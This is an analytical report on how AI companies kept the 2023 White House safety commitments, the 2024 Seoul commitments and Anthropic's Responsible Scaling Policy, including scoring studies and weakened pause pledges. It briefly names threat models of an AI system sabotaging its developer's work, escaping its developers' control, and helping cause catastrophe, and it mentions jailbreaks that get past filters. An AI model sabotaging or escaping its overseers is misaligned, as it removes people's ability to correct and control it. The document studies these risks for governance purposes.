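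The four researchers accepted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They read reports, policies and blog posts, used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more, and ignored press stories and leaks. Two of them made all 480 yes-or-no decisions separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. All four discussed the rest. Roughly half of the final answers were "yes", so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement of 76% is respectable, but many of the decisions still depended on judgment.

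OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52%. The table gives the results by commitment, using Wang and colleagues' scores for each company.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | 35% | 6 |
| Share information | 53% | 0 |
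| Guard model weights | 17% | 11 |
| Reward outside reports | 34% | 8 |
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Publish reports | 64% | 0 |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 0 |
| Work on large social problems | 35% | 5 |

The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main text, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI at 83%, but in the detailed table they have 80% and 73%. The figures for model weights, 17% and eleven companies at zero, are right if Palantir scored zero. In the detailed table, Palantir passes automatically because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, which changes the figures to 23% and ten companies. The detailed scores give an overall average of 53%. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but differences of a few points between companies mean little.

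The 92% score for marking AI-generated content also overstates how well companies kept that promise. Eight of the sixteen companies received all four points because their flagship models produced no images or sound, so they had nothing to mark. Across the whole study, companies received 36 points for promises that did not apply to them. Without those points, the overall average falls to about 50%.

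### How a company wins or loses a point

The companies promised several precautions, including "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers made this one of their three indicators on model weights. To meet it, a company must restrict access to staff who need it for their role, and the restriction must apply specifically to the weights. Limits on access to data or code do not count.

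They then looked for evidence. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection had said that it restricted access to data and code, and Cohere had limited access to its cloud infrastructure, but the researchers considered both measures too general to count. They found nothing from Apple. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI passed based on the evidence, and Palantir passed automatically.

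A pass adds one point out of 30, or 3.3 percentage points, to a company's total, and one out of three to its score on model weights. OpenAI also got the point for securing the place where it keeps its weights, but not the one for a programme to detect insider threats (theft or sabotage by its own staff). It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on this commitment.

Anthropic failed the access indicator because the researchers found that its safety policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they applied to weights. Yet on the next indicator, they gave Anthropic a point for "two-party controls" that it was introducing specifically to protect its weights. Requiring a second person's approval to reach the weights limits access to them. Google passed the access indicator with a general statement that only staff with a business need have access, and the paper's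 explanation of that point does not mention weights. A stricter or looser reader could easily have reversed both results.

### Silence or breach

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone, which is the biggest limit of their method. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, requires companies to publish anything about their conduct. A zero on any other commitment means that the researchers did not find enough evidence that the company kept it.

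The detailed scores allow a rough sorting of the zeros, which make up 224 of the 480 decisions. Only 40 of them fall under the commitment to publish reports, where a company that publishes nothing has broken its promise, at least if the model was in scope. The other 184 have to be examined case by case.

Companies that say little about how they protect model weights may still protect them well, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell services that detect insider threats, yet all three scored zero on insider threats because they had not said clearly that they used such protection for their own AI. It would be odd if none of them did. Several other zeros went to companies with little to protect once a model is released. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of the flagship models that the researchers scored, though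 they had still promised to protect those weights before release. The average score of 17% is therefore a much better measure of what companies disclosed about security than of how good their security was.

A lack of public evidence is more informative for programmes that reward outsiders for reporting faults in a company's AI, because a company can hardly run one without telling people about it. The eight companies that scored zero on outside reports therefore probably had no suitable programme. However, the scoring was stricter than the commitment, which was to set up bounties, contests or prizes, or to include AI in existing programmes. The researchers treated these as two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each scored 50% for doing one, although they had promised only one. If either is enough, the average on this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

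Some of the criteria were strict. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI, because the researchers wanted a lasting programme that covered AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but it did not qualify because its stated aim was only to explain capabilities. The researchers' standard is a fair reading of the text, but a company could score zero despite having done some work in this area.

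The best evidence that companies broke their commitments is in the 40 scores of zero for public reporting. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Amazon, Google and Meta described such testing for their flagship models but left out the results, though they had promised reports that "should include" them. Google presented its model, Gemini 1.0, as a match for GPT-4 or better, so it would be hard to argue that the model was not powerful enough for the commitments to cover.

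These companies seem to have openly broken one part of the promise, though they kept most of the rest. A defender could say that "should" is weaker than "will", or that the results were too dangerous to publish. Danger would justify withholding some results, but hardly all of them.

The scope limit is a better defence for smaller companies. The researchers scored Salesforce on its XGen models, which the company began releasing before it signed in September 2023. A model that already existed could not be more powerful than the company's most advanced model, so Salesforce may not have had to report on it.

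Self-assessment was no more reliable. Meta and Salesforce both read their promises so narrowly that their existing practices fulfilled them. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outside reports through a bounty programme that, as far as the researchers could tell, did not cover its AI systems.

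### Practices older than the promise

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because companies got points for work that, however good, they had begun before signing. Meta got one point for work on climate change and another for an AI course it had built with Georgia Tech, both based on sources from 2022, a year before it signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children based on a 2019 source.

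There are a few signs that the commitments influenced companies. Google extended its bounty programme to generative AI in 2023 in an announcement titled "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". Several companies also set up testing partnerships and joined new forums after July 2023. But ChatGPT had made AI safety a public issue well before then, and companies were also under pressure from customers, journalists and other governments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after a pledge, partly to show what they would not have done without it. The White House commitments did not require such a report from any of the sixteen signatories.

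In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Wang and her co-authors summarise her findings as showing evidence of progress on testing, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information, outside reports and public reporting.

Counting only what companies publish can also make them look better than they are. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research because of its Preparedness Framework. In the same year, it broke up its Superalignment team, which the press had reported was short of computing power. The researchers had excluded press reports for fairness, so the shortage could not affect the score. The White House commitments also included no promise about computing power. A company can therefore lead the table for one set of pledges while falling short on another.

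Competition for customers does not explain the ranking well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete most fiercely with each other, so they should have done badly if rivalry were the main reason for broken promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first signatories' existing business. These companies also had more safety staff, more to report and more attention from Washington. Competition is a better explanation for the differences within a single company's reports, where abilities that attract buyers are easier to find than test results that might put them off.

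### After the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The companies' commitments were not part of that order, so revoking it did not end them. They were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and revoking the order, if anything, moved away from such regulation. But the administration that had promised to remind the companies of them had left office, and the official text is now on an archived website whose contents are labelled "historical material".

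Six weeks later The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) covers both the report and the response from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

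Removing the page did not withdraw Anthropic's promises, particularly since the government had published their text, but it made them harder to find. Anthropic had been the best of the sixteen companies at making its promises easy to find, and Wang and colleagues praise it for a page that matched each pledge with the actions it had taken. If the removal was deliberate, politics explains it better than competition does. Displaying an old list could not have lost Anthropic customers to rivals, but it might have offended a new administration that disliked both Biden's AI policy and corporate work on bias. The page may also have disappeared for a more ordinary reason, such as a redesign of the site.

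On its voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic labels its practices with the pledges they help to fulfil. The labels include the G7's international code of conduct, the 2024 Seoul commitments and another Biden-era White House pledge, on sexual images shared without consent, but not the 2023 commitments. The page ends with a separate list of pledges, so a missing label is not a withdrawal, but it does suggest that Anthropic no longer organises its reporting around the 2023 commitments.

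Much of the conduct continued. Anthropic says it uses outside testers, runs bounty programmes, limits access to its models, and publishes a report with each new model family. It also still works with the government institute, since renamed, whose agreement with Anthropic earned the company the point for sharing information with government. Anthropic now has other reasons to do several of these things, including a California law on frontier AI, for which it has written a separate compliance framework.

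Laws like that one make it unclear when the 2023 commitments end. The text does not specify whether state or foreign rules count as "regulations", how much of the list they must cover, or whether the whole list ends at once. A company could argue that the California law and the EU's AI Act have replaced its promises on testing and reporting. It would have a much weaker case for dropping its promises to reward outside reports or guard unreleased weights from its own staff, unless those laws also covered them. Because the companies did not promise to announce when they considered the commitments over, any of them could stop keeping one without saying so.

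This makes a lapse hard to detect. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The station's summary does not mention the 2023 commitments, and a company can weaken its own safety policy while still keeping every White House commitment. Nobody has rescored the sixteen companies with evidence from after 2024, so there is no measure of how many of the practices survived the change of president.

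The next administration has since obtained its own pledge, which six companies signed in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

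## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI safety summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would decide in advance what level of risk was unacceptable and hold back any model whose risks it could not bring below that level. This was stricter than the White House commitments of ten months earlier, under which a company could publish alarming test results and still release the model.

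The UK and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the agreement. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which came from six countries:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
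- Canada: Cohere
- China: Zhipu, now called Z.ai
- France: Mistral AI

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had already signed the White House commitments. Four more companies joined the Seoul agreement later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. The UK government added new names to its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

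### What the companies promised

Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how the company chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one.

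The Seoul commitments repeated all eight White House promises as "current best practices", so seven companies that had never signed the American list accepted its contents. This also put the promises in a document from outside the United States before the change of US president.

The agreement applies only to frontier AI, which the companies defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company in second place can argue that its new model is outside the scope, as it can under one reading of the White House text. The promise to publish a framework has no such limit, because it applies to each company rather than to particular models.

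The commitments contain an escape clause, though it doesn't mention rivals. The companies wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, and that they would publish their reasons for any changes. The clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one about holding back a model, so a company can weaken even its most important promise if it publicly explains why.

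### What it costs to hold back a model

That most important promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It applies "in the extreme", when a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. In the earlier example of two companies, proper safety work cost $2 billion out of earnings of $10 billion. Holding back a new model can cost a company far more, because it has already paid to train the model and its customers can move to a rival with a newer one. A long enough delay could cost it most of the $10 billion.

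Halting development sets a company back more than halting release. A company that only withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, for instance to write code or help train the next model. If it also stops development, it falls behind on the next model. The companies didn't explain what stopping would involve. A developer usually finds out what a model can do by training it and then testing it, so it has already built the model by the time it discovers an intolerable risk. The promise to stop development probably means no further training and no stronger successor until safeguards are ready.

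Each company can limit how much the commitments restrict it, because it sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. Suppose tests show that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The company adds a filter that blocks such questions, decides that the remaining risk is below its threshold, and releases the model. If that judgment was reasonable, the company has kept its promise. But a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to overestimate how well its filter works, and the agreement created no outside body to check.

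Filters also depend on the company keeping control of the model. Mistral lets people download its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and someone who has the weights can retrain a model to answer questions it used to refuse. To keep the same promise, these companies might have to stop releasing weights where OpenAI could simply add a filter.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them. In March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's December 2025 update listed the same twelve.

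The timing suggests that the deadline worked. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, found in a November 2025 update that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year to at least twelve. If twelve is the right total, no more than five existed when the year began. At least seven companies therefore published a framework between January and March, around the time of the summit, and none of the remaining signatories did so in the nine months after it. The White House commitments set no dates, and no comparable increase in published frameworks followed them.

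But xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its three-month deadline. xAI published the final framework on 20 August 2025, six months after the summit.

Eight of the twenty companies had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In the UK government's announcement, Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman had said of the French summit, "We look forward to discussing our safety framework alongside other companies".

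Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but his company had not written down the risks it would refuse to take with its own models.

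Competition doesn't explain this pattern well. The companies competing most closely, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already had frameworks by August 2024, when METR first compared them. Most of those that published nothing are smaller or further from the frontier. They may have had fewer people to write a framework and drawn less press attention for not having one. The Paris summit also gave them little reason to hurry. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers there stressed the benefits of AI more than its risks.

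### What the frameworks contain

METR looked for nine elements in each framework: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, thorough testing, a schedule for tests, internal or external oversight, and a plan for updates. All twelve companies had written something about safeguards on release, oversight and updates. Only nine included capability thresholds, which METR did not find in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. Omitting them isn't automatically a breach, because the Seoul text allows a company to base its thresholds on other things, such as estimates of risk.

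The conditions for halting are the best test of the promise that costs the most. Nine companies included them for release and eight for development, but they weren't the same companies. Combining METR's comparison with its list of signatories gives this picture for December 2025:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework with conditions for halting both release and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
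| Conditions for halting release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| A framework with neither | Cohere |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Six of the twenty signatories had written both halves of the promise into their own rules. Cohere seems to have understood the agreement differently from the start. In the UK government's announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's attention to misinformation, data security and bias. The framework Cohere later published covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. These are real harms, but the Seoul text is about risks severe enough that they could make a company abandon a model.

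METR recorded whether each element was present, but not how strong it was. The Meta and xAI frameworks show how much strength matters. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. This committed Meta to a definite action, although Meta alone would judge when the commitment applied.

xAI's framework described procedures that the company "may utilize". It defined a catastrophe unusually precisely, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But, as the Future of Life Institute noted, xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This would let xAI release a model that had failed a benchmark, or standard test. METR counted xAI among the companies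 with conditions for halting release, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered its thresholds effectively non-binding. Both assessments are defensible, because METR looked at whether xAI had written about halting, while the reviewers considered whether it was obliged to halt.

A promise to halt also needs someone with the power to order it. In Seoul, the signatories promised to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping their commitments. At Meta, the chief AI officer decides whether to approve a release. But the Future of Life Institute found that neither xAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's names a decision-maker. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" approves releases. If the company's tests ever suggest that a halt is needed, it is unclear which part of the company could impose one against its executives' wishes.

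### Three releases in 2025

Critics soon began checking what companies did when they released new models. On 25 March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, to the public as "experimental", without a report on its safety tests. On 16 April, it published a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and risks. Outside experts complained that the card contained few details.

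In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to define when it considers a model deployed, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to disclose which governments and outside groups tested each model, and when. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, with the UK's AI Security Institute among the outside testers.

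The literal text favours Google on timing. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they did not promise to publish anything before release. A report published three weeks after release can still satisfy both promises. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the agreement's purpose, because outsiders can't question a decision to release a model if they see the evidence only after millions of people can use it.

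Google's use of the word "experimental" also deserves some suspicion. Anyone could try the model, so most people would say that Google had deployed it. If a company can avoid its duties by calling a public release an experiment, every promise tied to deployment becomes optional. It is unclear whether the Seoul text counts broad use within a company as deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after a period of such use.

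Competition probably contributed to the late report, though there is no direct evidence of this. A short model card costs almost nothing compared with training a model, but delaying a release three weeks to finish one can mean losing customers and attention to a rival. Google could have avoided the dispute by holding the release until the report was ready, but it evidently preferred not to wait.

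OpenAI gave a different defence in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. That claim fits the Seoul definition fairly well, because OpenAI already had more capable models, but accepting it leaves each company to decide which of its products need a report.

xAI could not use that defence. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, but published no safety report. The model card and the final version of the overdue framework both came in August, so xAI sold the model for about six weeks with neither a report nor a finished framework. Of the three cases, this is the nearest to an open breach. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which rarely happens between rivals.

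### How Google DeepMind and Meta treat their rivals

The Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, but Google DeepMind had introduced one by the Paris deadline. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's precautions do society much less good if others with equally dangerous models don't take them.

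This argument is fair for some risks. Suppose Google guards its weights so well that nobody can steal them, while a rival leaves an equally capable model unprotected. If a criminal group steals the rival's model, Google has spent a lot of money for little public benefit. But the argument depends on the rival's model being equally dangerous, so a company that is ahead can't use it. It also fails when each company adds to the total risk. If models might escape their developers' control, a second company taking that chance makes an accident more likely, but the first company's precautions still reduce the risk.

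Google DeepMind's thresholds themselves take less account of rivals. Its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as quoted by METR, is based on how much harm a model adds compared with a baseline without generative AI, which a rival's release doesn't change. A Google DeepMind model could therefore still cross the threshold after several rivals' models had done so, and the company would then have to decide whether its rivals' conduct excused it from applying the full safeguards.

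Meta's 2025 framework defined the critical level by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, this makes the threshold depend on what rivals have released. If Meta's new model could help a small group make a known pathogen, but a rival's model already on sale could too, Meta's model would not meet the threshold. Meta would then have no duty to stop, and would not need an escape clause to continue.

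This also makes some sense, since withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is available. However, if several companies used this rule, each could wait for another to cross the line and then follow. The first company's own rules would still have required it to stop, but one careless company would be enough to release all the others.

Meta changed the rule in April 2026, in a new document called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A model now reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, according to the Future of Life Institute. It can reach the critical level if continued development alone could do so. A model can contribute substantially even if a rival's model could too, so the new triggers look stricter than the old one. Meta also kept the "uniquely enable" test for some releases. It compares each model with a reference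 class of similar ones to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. However, the new framework seems weaker on what Meta must do once a model reaches a threshold.

### The review of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, Iowa Public Radio carried the same story as Delaware Public Media, about an outside review that found companies backing away from safety protocols. The review was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's index, because Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding that day and cited the institute as its source.

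Seven outside experts on AI safety and governance graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards but choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

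| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

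Companies that signed the Seoul agreement but published no framework got little credit for signing. Z.ai received the same grade for frameworks as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral did no better than DeepSeek, though neither Alibaba Cloud nor DeepSeek had signed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the tests, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a framework, since Meta did so while it was still releasing its weights.

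Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute's review reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had moved towards promising only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors, and OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival took fewer precautions. Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pause commitments, and Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer considered it a weakness that none of the developers has to apply its rules strictly if competitors don't.

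In December 2025, METR had credited six companies, including these four, with conditions for halting both release and development. The review did not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. If the reviewers are right, two years after Seoul no company they examined still had a firm promise to pause unilaterally.

The evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is less complete than the headline suggests. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, went further than the written review when she told Krishan (2026), for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that both companies had "voided those commitments entirely". But Google DeepMind's original promise, from May 2024, was not absolute. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model within limits. Dropping that promise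 would therefore be a smaller retreat than dropping an unconditional promise to stop.

The claim about Meta has better support. According to the institute, Meta's managers can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release after reviewing a model's remaining risk under the April 2026 framework. The institute's list does not include stopping development, which Meta had promised in 2025, though managers could presumably keep asking for safeguards until a project was abandoned.

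The grades deserve some caution. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on public information, could not verify what companies reported, and let each expert weigh the indicators differently. The report also contains small slips, such as a statement that no company did better than C- on existential safety when the highest grade in its table is D+. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns.

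The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. His claim goes further than the evidence in the review, since a clause about rivals allows a company to relax its safeguards but doesn't show that it plans to release something unsafe.

The finding about pauses depends much less on the experts' opinions than the grades do, because anyone who has kept the old versions of the dated, published documents can compare them with the new ones. The experts' outlook could affect how serious they think a change is, but not whether a sentence was removed.

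Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, blamed competition. He told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race and would lose out to competitors if they stopped alone. Several companies' own rules take rivals into account, which gives his explanation some support. The timing is also consistent with it. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions of their frameworks in April. Companies may find it easier to weaken a promise once the company with the strongest reputation for safety has done so. But two months is a short time to rewrite a long policy document, so some of these changes may already have been under way.

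None of this necessarily breaches the Seoul agreement, which let companies change their approaches, including their approach to halting, as long as they published their reasons. Whether Google DeepMind and Meta kept their commitments in 2026 therefore depends on whether they explained why they had changed their promises about pausing. By that standard, a company that openly announces it will no longer pause alone does better than one that removes the promise without comment.

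## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version was the first safety framework any AI company had written. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the industry's best-known promise, to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic said openly that its main reason was competition.

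### How the policy worked in 2023

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic built it on "if-then" commitments, which required certain safeguards if a model could do a certain dangerous thing. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy had four steps.

1. Anthropic described the abilities that would call for each level. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for instance, give real help with biological weapons. ASL-4 and above were largely blank, but Anthropic promised to write the tests for each new level by the time it had a model at the level below.
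2. It tested its models every three months. The tests had to leave a margin, so that a model that passed would still fall short of the next level if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold.
3. Each level came with two sets of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights.
4. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

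Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

The promise had effects before anyone had to pause. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, filters that read questions and answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, argued that the filters would never have become so hard to bypass without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Both were judging their own work, but the explanation is plausible, because a team can get help more easily if the next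 launch depends on it.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits to several small failures in the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the company could not confidently measure the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The company deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders could hardly have found, but it responded to two of them by loosening the rules it had missed, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

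### An escape clause that grew

The promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through two versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI itself would help in the defence. A merely careless rival would not have met that test.

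Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would press the US government to regulate. Several of the Seoul signatories still had no safety framework more than a year later, so a rival with weaker safeguards would not have been hard to find.

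Few readers would have noticed the broader escape clause in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. It was in a footnote, and Anthropic does not list it among the eleven notable changes to that version in the policy's changelog. Anthropic wrote there that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

### Insiders and the security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed another footnote to exclude more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

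Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the changelog. At this level, it said, the danger from weapons came from many people using a model without its filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other danger, an AI system sabotaging the company's own work, did not require theft.

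The second point is sound. The first is weaker, because a single thief could post the weights online, where anyone could run the model without filters. Anthropic may have been right that this was unlikely, but it reached that conclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Karnofsky later wrote that people in the company had read the ASL-3 security goal differently. Under one reading it was achievable but not very ambitious, and under another it was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. This doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4 would have failed the old standard, but if it had, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or use its escape clause, and the new footnote made both unnecessary.

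### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Many safeguards that used to be promises are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explained its reasons at length in the announcement but never used the word "pause".

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds:

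| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
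| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that the AI won't do so |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | Do ambitious security research, log and monitor its AI development, and assess its models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that thieves, insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

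The recommended security for the second and fourth rows is roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Williams and Freund explain that this would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic's old policy had committed it to this kind of protection for later models. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the officer in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

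As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. The central change is that it now starts from a lower level and will raise it only if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

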